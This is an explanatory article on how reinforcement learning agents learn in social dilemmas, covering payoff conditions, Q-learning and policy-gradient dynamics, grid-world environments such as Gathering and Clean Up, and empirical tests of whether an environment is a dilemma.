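# How reinforcement learning agents learn in social dilemmas

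## Social dilemmas and the agents that learn in them

In a social dilemma, each participant can gain by acting selfishly, but everyone does worse if all act selfishly than if all cooperate. Overfishing and congestion on a shared network are standard examples. Economists, psychologists, biologists and computer scientists all study social dilemmas. In *Learning to Resolve Social Dilemmas*, Fatima, Jennings and Wooldridge (2024) trace the study of how players learn in these games back to work by Flood in 1958.

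Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program called an agent learns by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and shifts its behaviour towards the actions that earned more. When several agents share an environment and each has its own reward, they can face the same kind of dilemma as a fleet of fishing boats.

### Two players and four payoffs

In the smallest social dilemma, two players each choose once whether to cooperate or defect, without knowing the other's choice. If the game is the same for both players, four payoffs describe it. Each player receives R (reward) when both cooperate and P (punishment) when both defect. When only one defects, the defector receives T (temptation) and the cooperator receives S (the sucker's payoff). Three games of this form have become standard. In the table, the first number of each pair is the first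 player's payoff.

| | Prisoner's Dilemma | Stag Hunt | Chicken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3, 3 | 4, 4 | 3, 3 |
| First cooperates, second defects | 0, 5 | 0, 3 | 1, 4 |
| First defects, second cooperates | 5, 0 | 3, 0 | 4, 1 |
| Both defect | 1, 1 | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| T − R | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| P − S | 1 | 2 | −1 |

The games are named after stories. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two suspects can each stay silent (cooperate) or testify against the other. In Stag Hunt, two hunters can catch a stag together, or either can go off and catch a hare alone. In Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other, and cooperating means swerving.

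Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, count a game of this kind as a social dilemma when its payoffs meet four conditions:

1. R > P: mutual cooperation beats mutual defection.
2. R > S: mutual cooperation beats cooperating with a defector.
3. 2R > T + S: mutual cooperation beats taking turns at exploiting each other.
4. T > R or P > S, or both: a player has some motive to defect.

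The third condition is the least obvious. If two players in the Prisoner's Dilemma above take turns defecting, they each average 2.5 per round, from alternating payoffs of 5 and 0. This is less than the 3 they would each get by always cooperating. If T were 7, taking turns would average 3.5, and always cooperating would no longer be their best joint plan.

The fourth condition separates the three games. Leibo and colleagues call T > R greed, because defecting on a cooperator yields more than cooperating with one, and P > S fear, because a player who expects defection does better to defect too. Both terms refer to differences between payoffs, not to an agent's inner state. The Prisoner's Dilemma has both greed and fear, the Stag Hunt has only fear, and Chicken has only greed. If a player is certain that the partner will cooperate, there is no motive to defect in the Stag Hunt, where cooperating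 yields 4 and defecting yields 3. The same certainty makes defection the better choice in Chicken, while in the Prisoner's Dilemma defection is better whatever the partner does.

Game theorists use two basic ideas to predict play. A dominant action gives a player the highest payoff whatever the other player does. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices from which no player can gain by changing alone. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defection is dominant because it yields 5 rather than 3 if the partner cooperates, and 1 rather than 0 if the partner defects. Mutual defection is therefore the only equilibrium of a single round. The Stag Hunt has no dominant action and has two equilibria in which players do not randomise, one where both cooperate and one where both defect. Chicken also has two such equilibria, in which one player defects and the other cooperates.

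In these last two games, a player's best choice depends on the probability p that the partner cooperates. In the Stag Hunt, hunting the stag earns 4p on average and catching the hare earns 2 + p, so cooperating is better only if p exceeds two thirds. In Chicken, swerving earns 1 + 2p on average and driving on earns 4p, so cooperating is better only if p is below one half.

Researchers disagree about which of these games count as social dilemmas. According to Fatima and colleagues, Dawes in the 1970s required defection to be dominant, which leaves only the Prisoner's Dilemma, while Liebrand's looser 1983 definition includes all three games. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018), in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, require that no cooperative behaviour, meaning behaviour that maximises the players' total payoff, forms an equilibrium. Chicken meets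 this requirement and the Stag Hunt does not. The four conditions above include all three games. Calling a game a social dilemma therefore does not specify whether agents have to overcome temptation or only distrust, and a remedy for one may not work for the other.

### How a single agent learns

An agent's policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation the agent may observe. Its return is the discounted sum of its rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on, where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. A small change in γ can greatly change the weight of distant rewards. At 0.99, the default in Leibo and colleagues' experiments, a reward 100 steps away keeps 37% of its weight. At 0.96, which *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) uses for two of its games, the same reward keeps less than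 2%.

The value of a state is the return an agent can expect from that state onwards under a particular policy. The Q-value of an action is the expected return from taking that action and then following the policy. In *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning*, Du, Leibo and colleagues (2023) divide learning algorithms into those that estimate these values and those that adjust the policy directly.

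Q-learning belongs to the first family. The agent keeps an estimate Q(s, a) for each action a in each state s. After every step, it moves the estimate for the action it took a fraction α of the way towards r + γ max Q(s′, a′), which is the reward it received plus the discounted estimate for the best action in the next state s′. For example, if an agent in a one-round Prisoner's Dilemma has an estimate of 3 for defection and receives 5 for defecting on a cooperator, the estimate rises to 3.2 when α = 0.1. The agent usually picks the action with the highest estimate, but occasionally picks at random to explore.

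The second family consists mainly of policy gradient methods. The agent chooses actions according to its current probabilities, and each update makes an action more likely in proportion to the return that followed it. Implementations usually first subtract a baseline from the return, such as the value of the state, so that actions that turned out worse than expected become less likely.

A policy can also depend on what happened earlier. As Foerster and colleagues explain, if two agents play the Prisoner's Dilemma repeatedly and remember only the previous round, each agent's policy consists of five probabilities: the chance of cooperating in the first round, and after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. An agent whose probabilities are all zero always defects. Tit-for-tat, the best-known alternative, cooperates first and then copies the partner's last action. Repeating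 the game endlessly also gives it infinitely many equilibria, some of them cooperative, and the equilibrium concept alone does not determine which one a pair of learners will reach.

### Several learners at once

A Markov game extends the setting to more than one agent. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions for each agent, a rule that gives the probability of each next state given the current state and all agents' actions, and a reward function for each agent. Often each agent sees only part of the state. The one-round games in the table are Markov games with a single state.

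The simplest way to train agents in a Markov game is to run a single-agent algorithm separately for each. Each agent, called an independent learner, updates from its own observations, actions and rewards, and treats the other agents as part of the environment. Because the other agents are learning too, this environment is non-stationary, meaning that the same action in the same state brings different results as training goes on. In the Stag Hunt, for example, cooperation earns 3.6 on average and defection 2.9 while the partner cooperates 90% of the time. If the partner's learning lowers its rate of cooperation to 50%, the averages become 2.0 and 2.5. Defection is now the better action, even though the payoff table and the first agent's behavior have not changed.

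Q-learning is proven to converge for a single agent in a finite environment with fixed rules, but that guarantee does not hold here. Old experience also becomes outdated as the partner's behaviour changes. To keep the estimates current, Leibo and colleagues trained each agent on a stored batch of 100,000 recent transitions and continually replaced the oldest. They describe independence as a form of bounded rationality, because neither agent reasons about the other's learning. Foerster and colleagues point to this omission when they discuss why independent learners so often end up defecting in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma.

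### Larger groups

With more than two players, social dilemmas come in two main forms. In a public goods dilemma, an individual gives up something to provide a benefit that everyone shares. Suppose five players can each give up 1 unit to produce 3 units, which the group divides equally. A contributor gets back only 0.6 units from its own contribution, so it loses 0.4 by contributing, whatever the others do. Yet each player gains 2 units if all five contribute and nothing if nobody does.

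In a commons dilemma, a user who takes more of a shared resource gets the whole gain, while all users share the loss. The resource is a common-pool resource, such as a fishery or a groundwater basin, which is hard to keep people out of and where whatever one user takes is unavailable to the rest. Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, distinguish the stock of such a resource from the flow it yields, and overuse now reduces the flow later. Suppose one more fish is worth 1 to whoever catches it but reduces the value of five users' future catches by a total of 3, shared equally. The catcher loses 0.6 in future catches and so has a net gain of 0.4. A sole owner would lose all 3 and so would leave the fish alone.

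Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, extend the two-player conditions to groups. Each player's reward when everyone cooperates must be higher than when everyone defects, and higher than a lone cooperator's reward. Fear is present if defecting earns more than cooperating when few others cooperate, and greed is present if defecting earns more when many do. They include no counterpart to 2R > T + S, so a game can qualify even if the group does best when only some members cooperate, as in one of the most common test environments.

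### Three test environments

Much of the research uses small grid worlds that resemble video games. One of them, *Commons Harvest*, is a commons dilemma in which players collect apples worth 1 point each. Apples grow back faster when there are more uncollected apples nearby. If players strip an area bare, nothing grows there for the rest of the episode, which lasts 1,000 steps in Perolat and colleagues' original version. *Social diversity and social preferences in mixed-motive reinforcement learning* (2020) uses a variant in which apples grow in separate patches, and a patch survives as long as one apple remains in it. Players can also fire a beam at one another. In the original version, a hit removes the target for 25 steps. In the variant with patches, the target loses 50 points and the shooter loses 1.

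Perolat and colleagues also trained one agent alone on a small map, and it learned to harvest at a sustainable rate, so the learning algorithm was capable of learning restraint. In a group, however, another agent may take an apple left on the tree.

*Clean Up* is a public goods dilemma. Apples, again worth 1, grow in an orchard, but a nearby river fills with pollution at a constant rate. The dirtier the river, the slower the apples grow, and past a threshold they stop growing. In the seven-player version in *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), a suite of multi-agent test environments, cleaning works only at short range, so a player has to leave the orchard to clean and earns nothing while doing so. Apples grow fastest when two players clean at the same time. The other five can eat without harming the group as long as someone is cleaning. In Hughes and colleagues' version, the episode starts with the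 pollution just past the threshold, so nobody earns anything until someone cleans.

Lerer and Peysakhovich introduced the *Coin Game*, or Coins, on a five-by-five board. Two players, red and blue, collect red and blue coins that appear at random places. A player gains 1 for picking up any coin, but if it has the other player's colour, the other player loses 2. Suppose the two colours are equally common and each player is equally likely to reach a coin first when both go for it. On average, per coin, each player earns 0.5 if both collect only their own colour and 0 if both collect everything. If only one collects everything, that player earns 0.75 and the other loses 0.25. These payoffs are, in order, R, P, T and S of a Prisoner's Dilemma, with greed and fear both equal to 0.25.

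### Why cooperation is a property of a policy

In these environments, a single action doesn't show whether an agent is cooperating. In the Coin Game, whether a step to the left is kind or selfish depends on which coin the player is heading for and what it does over the following steps. Picking an apple in Commons Harvest does no lasting harm while others remain in the patch, but picking the last one destroys the patch. *Melting Pot 2.0* includes a Clean Up test in which three newcomers join four players who clean the river regardless, so the newcomers serve the group best by eating. Even in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a defection can come from tit-for-tat, in response to the partner's defection, or from a policy that always defects.

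For this reason Leibo and colleagues apply their four conditions to the long-run payoffs of whole policies, and call a Markov game that meets them a sequential social dilemma. Researchers then have to decide which policies count as cooperative, usually by measuring behaviour and setting a threshold. *SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a faster reimplementation of many of these environments, counts the own-colour coins a player collects, the apples left on the map, and the river tiles cleaned. These counts can mislead. A player that grabs every coin also collects many of its own colour, so the share of matching coins, which Foerster and colleagues report, is more informative than the number. In Clean Up, a player that never cleans may be free-riding, or it may be eating apples while two others take their turn in the river.

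An agent's observations also limit which policies it can follow. Lerer and Peysakhovich note that in the Coin Game, the current board does not show what the partner did earlier. An agent without memory therefore cannot reward past cooperation, so two such agents cannot sustain cooperation through reciprocity.

Leibo and colleagues stress that an agent learns whether to cooperate at the same time as it learns how, and that either cooperation or defection may be harder to learn. In Clean Up, an untrained agent has to find the river, aim at the pollution, and connect cleaning with apples that appear later and elsewhere. An agent that stays in the orchard may do so because the payoffs favour free-riding, or because it never learned what cleaning does.

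## What self-interested learners do in each kind of dilemma

An independent policy-gradient learner shifts its behaviour in whatever direction raises its own payoff, given what its partner currently does. In a one-round game, a short calculation gives this direction. Suppose the agent cooperates with probability p and its partner with probability q. The agent's expected payoff is

V = pqR + p(1 − q)S + (1 − p)qT + (1 − p)(1 − q)P

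and the slope of V in p, which is the payoff gained per unit of extra cooperation, is

q(R − T) + (1 − q)(S − P).

The first term is greed weighted by the chance that the partner cooperates, and the second is fear weighted by the chance that the partner defects, both with their signs reversed. Hutter (2021), in *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents*, calls this kind of gradient naive because it holds the partner's parameters fixed although the partner is also learning. Hutter's agents store a number that an S-shaped function converts into the probability p. This multiplies the slope by p(1 − p), which slows learning when p is near 0 or 1 but never reverses its direction.

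| | Slope | Partner always defects | Partner cooperates half the time | Partner always cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | −1 − q | −1 | −1.5 | −2 |
| Stag Hunt | 3q − 2 | −2 | −0.5 | 1 |
| Chicken | 1 − 2q | 1 | 0 | −1 |

### Learning in a single round

In the Prisoner's Dilemma the slope is negative for every q, so the agent always learns to defect. The slope is steepest against a partner that always cooperates, so one agent's cooperation makes the other learn to defect faster. Training two such learners for longer only brings them closer to mutual defection.

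In the Stag Hunt, the slope changes sign at q = 2/3. If both agents start out cooperating more often than that, each gives the other a reason to cooperate still more, and they end up hunting the stag together. If both start below 2/3, they end up hunting hares. If they start on opposite sides, the more cooperative agent becomes less cooperative while the other becomes more so, and the outcome depends on which of them crosses 2/3 first. Agents that adjust p and q directly and at the same speed reach mutual cooperation if p + q starts above 4/3, and mutual defection if it starts below. For example, they learn to cooperate if they start at 0.9 and 0.5, but to defect if they start at 0.8 and 0.5. Only two ninths of all possible starting pairs lead to cooperation. Untrained agents that act at random start at 0.5 each, so they learn to defect.

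The tipping point depends on the payoffs and equals (P − S) / ((P − S) + (R − T)). Leibo and colleagues use a Stag Hunt in which mutual defection pays 1 instead of 2, which lowers the tipping point to 1/2, where random agents start. In the original game, paying each agent the average of the two agents' rewards would lower it to 1/6. In *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, Garrido-Merchán (2026) analyses a game that pays both players 3 if they both choose one action, 1 if they both choose the other, and nothing if they choose differently. Its tipping point is 1/4. If each player initially expects the other to choose the better action with probability 0.49, and always gives the best reply to the other's past behaviour, both choose that action from the first step onward.

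Agents can fail in this way even when their interests align completely. In another of Garrido-Merchán's examples, two agents always receive the same payoff and choose among three actions. If both choose the first, they get 10, but if one chooses the first and the other the second, they lose 20. Against a partner that is still choosing at random, the first action averages −3.33, the second −4.67 and the third 1.33. Independent learners therefore settle on the third action, which earns them 4. The best action looks bad during training because each agent averages over a partner that has not yet learned to choose it too, and hunting stag looks bad to an untrained agent for the same reason.

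Exploration does not by itself destroy cooperation in the Stag Hunt. If agents act at random with probability ε, a partner that has learned to cooperate does so with probability 1 − ε/2, and one that has learned to defect cooperates with probability ε/2. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026) evaluates the slope at these two values for a Q-learner playing against a copy of itself. Cooperation and defection are both locally stable if the slope is positive at the first value and negative at the second. For the Stag Hunt used here, with ε = 0.1, the slopes are 0.85 and −1.85, and cooperation remains stable until ε reaches two thirds. But local stability only means that small disturbances die out. Garrido-Merchán notes that, over a long run, noisy independent learners tend to select the risk-dominant equilibrium. In this Stag Hunt, that is mutual defection, because defecting is the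 better reply to a partner equally likely to cooperate or defect.

In Chicken, the two agents learn opposite behaviours. An agent learns to swerve (cooperate) if its partner mostly drives on, and to drive on if its partner mostly swerves. At p = q = 1/2 both slopes are zero and each agent averages 2, but the balance is unstable. If one agent swerves 51% of the time and the other 49%, the first gains slightly by swerving more and the second by swerving less, which widens the gap. Eventually one agent always swerves and earns 1, while the other never does and earns 4. Their total is 5, compared with 6 if both swerved. Small chance differences in initialisation or sampling determine which agent swerves, and, as Hutter points out, each player prefers a different one of these equilibria. The average rate of cooperation doesn't distinguish this outcome from two agents acting at random, since it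 is 50% in both cases.

### When repetition makes cooperation possible

If the same two agents meet repeatedly, an agent that defects now can lose its partner's cooperation later. Whether this loss outweighs the immediate gain depends on the discount factor γ. Garrido-Merchán works this out for the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs used here.

Take first a pair of agents that cooperate until the other defects, and then defect forever. Game theorists call this policy grim trigger. An agent that keeps cooperating earns 3 in every round, for a return of 3/(1 − γ). If it defects, it earns 5 once and then 1 in every later round, which gives 5 + γ/(1 − γ). Cooperation is at least as good when

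3 ≥ 5(1 − γ) + γ, which means γ ≥ 1/2.

In general the threshold is (T − R)/(T − P).

Tit-for-tat punishes a defection for only one round, so it needs a higher discount factor to sustain cooperation. Permanent defection against tit-for-tat brings the same return as before and again beats cooperation only if γ is below 1/2. But an agent can also alternate between defecting and cooperating. If it defects first, it earns 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, for a return of 5/(1 − γ²). Always cooperating is at least as good only when 3(1 + γ) ≥ 5, so the threshold rises to 2/3, or (T − R)/(R − S) in general.

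| Return against tit-for-tat | γ = 0.4 | γ = 0.6 | γ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 5.00 | 7.50 | 15.00 |
| Always defect | 5.67 | 6.50 | 9.00 |
| Alternate, defecting first | 5.95 | 7.81 | 13.89 |

With a discount factor of γ = 0.6, cooperation can be an equilibrium between two grim-trigger agents but not between two tit-for-tat agents. Garrido-Merchán warns that an experimenter who finds defection at γ = 0.4 and cooperation at γ = 0.6 may therefore have measured the threshold set by the payoffs rather than a property of the learning algorithm.

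In the Stag Hunt, mutual cooperation is already an equilibrium of a single round, so players need no threat of punishment to sustain it at any discount factor. In Chicken, permanent mutual defection is a poor threat because the punisher earns 0 by defecting and could earn 1 by yielding. A more credible threat is that whoever defects first has to yield in every later round. The defector then earns 4 once and 1 thereafter, so cooperation holds if γ is at least 1/3.

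### Why learners miss the cooperative equilibrium

All of these thresholds apply only if the partner already retaliates. They show that neither agent would leave a cooperative arrangement once it exists, but not how two learners would reach one. Mutual defection also remains an equilibrium of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma at every discount factor. According to the folk theorem, if the agents are patient enough and can condition their actions on past play, nearly every feasible pair of average payoffs in which both get more than 1 is the outcome of some equilibrium. Garrido-Merchán gives the example of 4.3 for one agent and 1.01 for the other.

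Gradient learners end in defection largely because of where they start. Suppose the partner cooperates half the time regardless of what happened before. The agent's choice then has no effect on the partner's later behaviour, so the slope is −1.5, as in a single round, and the discount factor makes no difference. The agent learns to defect after every kind of previous round, and its partner, in the same situation, does too.

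An agent gains from cooperating only if its partner's behaviour depends strongly enough on its own. If the partner cooperates half the time overall, cooperating once lowers the agent's immediate reward by about 1.5. It also makes the partner more likely to cooperate in the next round than if the agent had defected, by a difference d. The partner's cooperation is worth 3 to an agent that cooperates and 4 to one that defects. If the agent does each half the time, and γ = 0.9, the expected benefit is 0.9 × 3.5 × d, or 3.15d. This exceeds the immediate loss only if d is above about 0.48. Randomly initialised agents usually start far below that, and their early updates make them even less responsive, because each agent does better by defecting against a partner that does not respond to it.

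Hutter reports the same outcome for plain gradient learners, which do not learn tit-for-tat even when the game is repeated.

### Q-learners with a memory

Q-learners can escape this trap, but only under some settings. A Q-learner that remembers one round estimates the value of cooperating and of defecting after each of the four possible outcomes of that round. If it always takes the action with the higher estimate, it has 16 possible policies. In *Symmetric equilibrium of multi-agent reinforcement learning in repeated prisoner's dilemma*, Usui and Ueda (2021) found that three of these can form an equilibrium when both agents use the same one: always defecting, grim trigger, and win-stay-lose-shift. The agents took turns learning, each while the other's policy stayed fixed, until the estimates stopped changing. Win-stay-lose-shift was an equilibrium when the discount factor was large enough.

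An agent that plays win-stay-lose-shift repeats its last action if it received T or R and switches if it received P or S. It therefore cooperates if both players chose the same action in the last round, and defects if they chose different ones. This makes it robust to mistakes. If two such agents are cooperating and one defects by accident, both defect in the next round and cooperate again in the round after that. But a single accident between two grim-trigger agents ends cooperation for good. Such accidents are routine among Q-learners because they keep making random moves to explore.

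Zheng, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm*, reproduce a map of how a pair of Q-learners behaves at different learning rates α and discount factors γ. The map comes from work that Ding and colleagues published in 2023. The game is a Prisoner's Dilemma with T = 1.2, R = 1, P = 0 and S = −0.2, and each agent explores 1% of the time. The map has three regions:

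- **High cooperation**, at a low learning rate and a high discount factor.
- **Low cooperation**, at a low learning rate and a low discount factor.
- **Full defection**, over the rest of the map.

The learning rate controls how fast an agent overwrites its experience. After ten further updates, an old estimate keeps 35% of its weight if α = 0.1, but only 0.1% if α = 0.5. At α = 0.5, a few unlucky rounds can reverse the agent's preference, which makes it hard for the partner to learn from the agent's behaviour. In the high-cooperation region, the agents settle into win-stay-lose-shift. Near the edges of that region, one agent earns noticeably more than the other, while elsewhere their rewards are nearly equal.

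These regions apply to a mild dilemma, in which greed and fear are both 0.2 and mutual cooperation pays 1 more than mutual defection, and not to the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. An agent that defects once against a win-stay-lose-shift partner, and then follows win-stay-lose-shift itself, earns T and then P before cooperation resumes, instead of R twice. Cooperating is at least as good if the discount factor γ is at least (T − R)/(R − P). This threshold is 0.2 in the mild game and 1 in the harsher one, so win-stay-lose-shift cannot be an equilibrium in the harsher game for any γ below 1.

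Experiments that vary the strength of the dilemma give similar results. *Evolution of cooperation with Q-learning* (2024) uses the same form of payoffs, with greed and fear both equal to a number b, and follows pairs of Q-learners from all 16 combinations of initial preferences. In one of its three schemes for what the agents observe, only mutual cooperation is stable at b = 0.1, and only mutual defection is stable at b = 0.4. Both are stable at b = 0.2 and 0.3, where the initial preferences determine which one the agents reach.

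Meylahn and Schäfer (2026), in *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners*, offer a formula for where cooperation gives way to defection. They keep exploration constant, so their agents never settle permanently, and the question becomes what share of the time the pair spends in cooperative policies. The idea behind the formula is that an agent leaves an equilibrium when random fluctuations reverse the order of its two estimates in some state, which is easiest in the state where they are closest together. By comparing this smallest gap under win-stay-lose-shift and under constant defection, they predict that cooperation dominates when

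γ > 2(T + P − R − S) / ((1 − ε)[2(R − P) − ε(R + T − P − S)]).

With almost no exploration, the right-hand side reduces to (greed + fear) / (R − P). For the payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 this is 1.5, which no discount factor can exceed, so the formula predicts that defection dominates however patient the agents are. For the mild game it is 0.4. More exploration makes cooperation harder to sustain, raising the discount factor required in the mild game to 0.41 when ε = 0.01, 0.51 when ε = 0.1, and 0.66 when ε = 0.2.

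Meylahn and Schäfer tested the formula on 13,680 combinations of payoffs and learning settings, with ten runs of 200 million rounds for each. They scored its predictions with a measure on which 1 is perfect and a rule that always gives the same answer gets at most 0.5. The formula scored about 0.95 at predicting whether mutual defection took up most of the time, but only 0.6 to 0.7 for mutual cooperation. Above the threshold, agents spend a good deal of time in rounds where only one of them cooperates. The formula is therefore better at predicting where mutual defection stops taking up most of the time than where full cooperation begins. It does not include the learning rate, which seems to conflict with the map above, but Meylahn and Schäfer tested only rates from 0.1 to 0.2.

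The effect of exploration also depends on the game and on how exploration changes over time. *Trust or Check?*, a 2026 study of a game between users and the creators of AI systems, finds the opposite of what the formula predicts. Raising the exploration rate from 0.01 to 0.1 at a low learning rate made the creators' cooperation more robust to the users' monitoring costs. In many earlier experiments on pricing algorithms, exploration faded to zero. Meylahn and Schäfer cite critics, including Abada and Lambin, who identify this fading as a main cause of apparent cooperation in such experiments. Two agents can get stuck on high prices because they have stopped trying other prices, rather than because either would punish a deviation.

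Learning depends on what an agent remembers as well as how long it remembers it. According to Zheng and colleagues, many early studies gave each agent only its own previous action as its state, so it couldn't track how its partner responded. With many partners, an agent can instead have too much to learn. *Evolution of cooperation with Q-learning* (2026), a later paper with the same main title as the one on dilemma strength, places Q-learners on a grid and varies how many neighbours each observes. When agents observed few neighbours, a higher learning rate reduced cooperation, because they experienced every situation often and gained nothing by discarding older experience. When they observed many, a higher learning rate increased cooperation, because most situations were rare and a fast learner learned more from each one. With γ at 0.7 or below, cooperation was negligible however many neighbours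 agents observed.

Such small models may also help us understand people. *On the Emergence of Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Schaefer, 2022) compared Q-learners that remember one round with human players in laboratory experiments under similar conditions. The correlation between their cooperation rates was consistently above 0.8. This indicates that both respond to payoffs in similar ways, but not that they learn by the same process.

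### Gathering and Wolfpack

The agents in these models choose between two ready-made actions. In 2017, Leibo and colleagues studied agents that also had to learn how to carry out cooperation and defection. They trained pairs of independent deep Q-networks, which estimate Q-values with a neural network, in two grid-world games. The networks were small for the time, with two hidden layers of 32 units each by default. Each agent saw an image of the area around it, reaching 15 squares ahead and 10 to either side, and could move, turn, stand still or fire a beam. The share of actions that agents chose at random fell from 100% to 10% during training.

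In Gathering, two players collect apples worth 1 point each, and every apple grows back after a fixed delay. A player hit twice by the other's beam drops out of the game for a set time. Hitting the other player earns no reward, so the only reason to do it is to collect apples without competition. Leibo and colleagues measured defection as the rate of beam use while both players were present. They varied how quickly apples grew back and how long a hit player stayed out.

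After 40 million steps of training, agents used the beam often when apples were scarce or when a hit removed the rival for a long time. They used it less when apples were plentiful and removals were short. These differences appeared early in training, and later changes in the rate of beam use were almost always increases. Peaceful policies then played against aggressive ones, and the average returns were put into payoff tables. Most of the tables that qualified as social dilemmas were Prisoner's Dilemmas. Greed was one reason to be aggressive, because an aggressive player could remove a peaceful one and take all the apples. Fear was another, because two aggressive players tended to remove each other in turn, which gave each some time alone with the apples, while a peaceful player facing an aggressive one had none.

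In Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey. When either wolf touches it, every wolf within a given distance, the capture radius, receives a reward, and the reward is larger if both are within it. A wolf's level of defection is measured by how often it captures the prey alone. Joint captures became more common as the bonus for them grew and as the capture radius widened. The wolves learned two ways to cooperate: in some runs they met first and then hunted together, and in others one wolf found the prey and waited for its partner. Across the different settings, the tables of average returns included examples of the Prisoner's Dilemma, the Stag Hunt and Chicken.

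Leibo and colleagues then changed the agents while keeping the games the same:

| Change to the agents | Gathering | Wolfpack |
|---|---|---|
| Higher discount factor | More defection | More defection |
| Larger batch of stored experience | Less defection | Less defection |
| Larger network | More defection | Less defection |

Increasing the batch size from 100,000 transitions to a million gave each agent more experience of its partner's behaviour. In Gathering, this may have helped agents dodge the beam more than it helped them aim it. In Wolfpack, it gave the wolves more opportunity to learn to hunt together.

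Larger networks made agents more aggressive in Gathering and more cooperative in Wolfpack because they can represent more complicated behaviour, and the harder behaviour to learn was defection in Gathering and cooperation in Wolfpack. A peaceful player in Gathering can go from apple to apple and almost ignore the other player, while an aggressive one has to track a moving rival, line up with it and hit it twice. In Wolfpack, a lone wolf only needs to chase the prey, while a cooperating wolf must also track its partner's position. This explanation fits both results, but the experiments compared only two network sizes and included no separate measure of how hard each behaviour was to learn. Even if the explanation is wrong, the opposite effects are still a problem for any prediction based on payoffs alone, since both games can produce a Prisoner's Dilemma payoff table.

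A higher discount factor encourages defection in Gathering, whereas in the repeated matrix game patience makes cooperation easier to sustain. Defecting in Gathering means spending time aiming now in order to collect more apples later, and a patient agent gives those later apples more weight. The agents also acted on the current image alone, so, like agents without memory in the Coin Game, they had little scope for reciprocity. When apples grew back faster than one player could collect them, even patient agents did not learn to attack, because removing the rival gained them nothing. By contrast, Zheng and colleagues describe a 2023 model, also based on deep Q-networks, in which a higher discount factor enlarged clusters of cooperators until the whole population cooperated. Raising the discount factor favours whichever behaviour brings more reward later, and only the structure of the game determines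 whether that behaviour is cooperation or defection.

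## Testing whether an environment is a social dilemma

The payoff tables for Gathering and Wolfpack came from empirical game-theoretic analysis, a method for games that are too complicated to solve on paper. Researchers choose a few policies, let them play one another in simulation, and treat each policy as a single choice in a small game whose payoffs are the average returns. The survey *Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (2024) traces the word "empirical" to the use of simulation, sampling and machine learning at a time when most game theorists worked by deduction. Garrido-Merchán points out that researchers then measure the dilemma instead of assuming it, and that it is a property of the table of policies, not of any single state.

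### Building the payoff table

Leibo and colleagues define the four payoffs as long-run values. Let V(π, π′; s) be the expected discounted return of a player who follows policy π against a partner who follows π′, starting from state s. For a cooperative policy C and a defecting policy D,

R(s) = V(C, C; s)

P(s) = V(D, D; s)

S(s) = V(C, D; s)

T(s) = V(D, C; s)

A Markov game is a sequential social dilemma if these values meet the four conditions from at least one state. In practice, the test has five steps:

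1. Obtain a set of cooperative policies and a set of defecting ones.
2. Draw a policy for each player and play an episode. Repeat this for all four combinations of cooperator and defector.
3. Average the returns for each combination. The result is the empirical payoff matrix.
4. Check that R > P, R > S and 2R > T + S, and that T > R or P > S.
5. Name the game from the signs of greed and fear.

| | Fear (P > S) | No fear |
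|---|---|---|
| **Greed (T > R)** | Prisoner's Dilemma | Chicken |
| **No greed** | Stag Hunt | Not a dilemma |

Some settings of Gathering and Wolfpack failed the test because, in their tables, either mutual cooperation did not score higher than mutual defection or there was neither greed nor fear.

The definition assumes that the two players are interchangeable. If they have different roles, a researcher has to estimate eight payoffs instead of four. *Fairness over Equality* (2026) studies such games and states the conditions separately for each player. Averaging the two players' payoffs can hide a difference between them. If one player gains 1 by defecting on a cooperator and the other loses 0.5, the average greed is 0.25, even though only the first player has a reason to exploit a cooperator.

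### Obtaining the two kinds of policy

Leibo and colleagues obtained their policies by changing the environment. They trained cooperators with plentiful apples and short removals in Gathering, and with a wide capture radius and a large bonus for joint captures in Wolfpack. They trained defectors with the opposite settings. They then classified policies by a measure of behaviour, such as the rate of beam use. A policy below a lower threshold counts as cooperative, one above an upper threshold counts as defecting, and one in between counts as neither. An agent trained among plentiful apples may be bad at finding scarce ones, which would lower R for reasons unrelated to its peacefulness.

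Hughes and colleagues instead restricted what some agents could do. In their version of Commons Harvest, cooperators could not gather apples where few were left. In Clean Up, free-riders could not clean, and the other agents received a small group reward to encourage cleaning. These restrictions guarantee the difference in behaviour, but the researcher must already know which behaviour counts as cooperation.

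Changing only the reward requires less knowledge of the game. Guo and colleagues treated agents trained on a team reward as cooperators and agents trained on their own reward as defectors. But a team reward does not always produce the best cooperators. In Clean Up, agents that shared only part of their reward earned more, so measuring R with team-trained agents gives too low a value. Agents trained only alongside other cooperators have never met a defector, which makes their S hard to interpret.

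A researcher can also write the policies by hand. In the Coin Game, one program could walk to the nearest coin of its own colour and another to the nearest coin of any colour, so that they differ only in whether they avoid the other player's coins. Writing policies by hand is much harder in Clean Up, where cooperators have to divide the work among themselves. *OpenSocialJax* (2026) instead describes the roles in words and gives the descriptions to a language model, GPT-6-Luna. The prompts for cooperators and defectors are identical apart from the role. The defector's role is only to pursue its own interest, and it may still clean, so its behaviour depends on how well the model works out what is in its interest.

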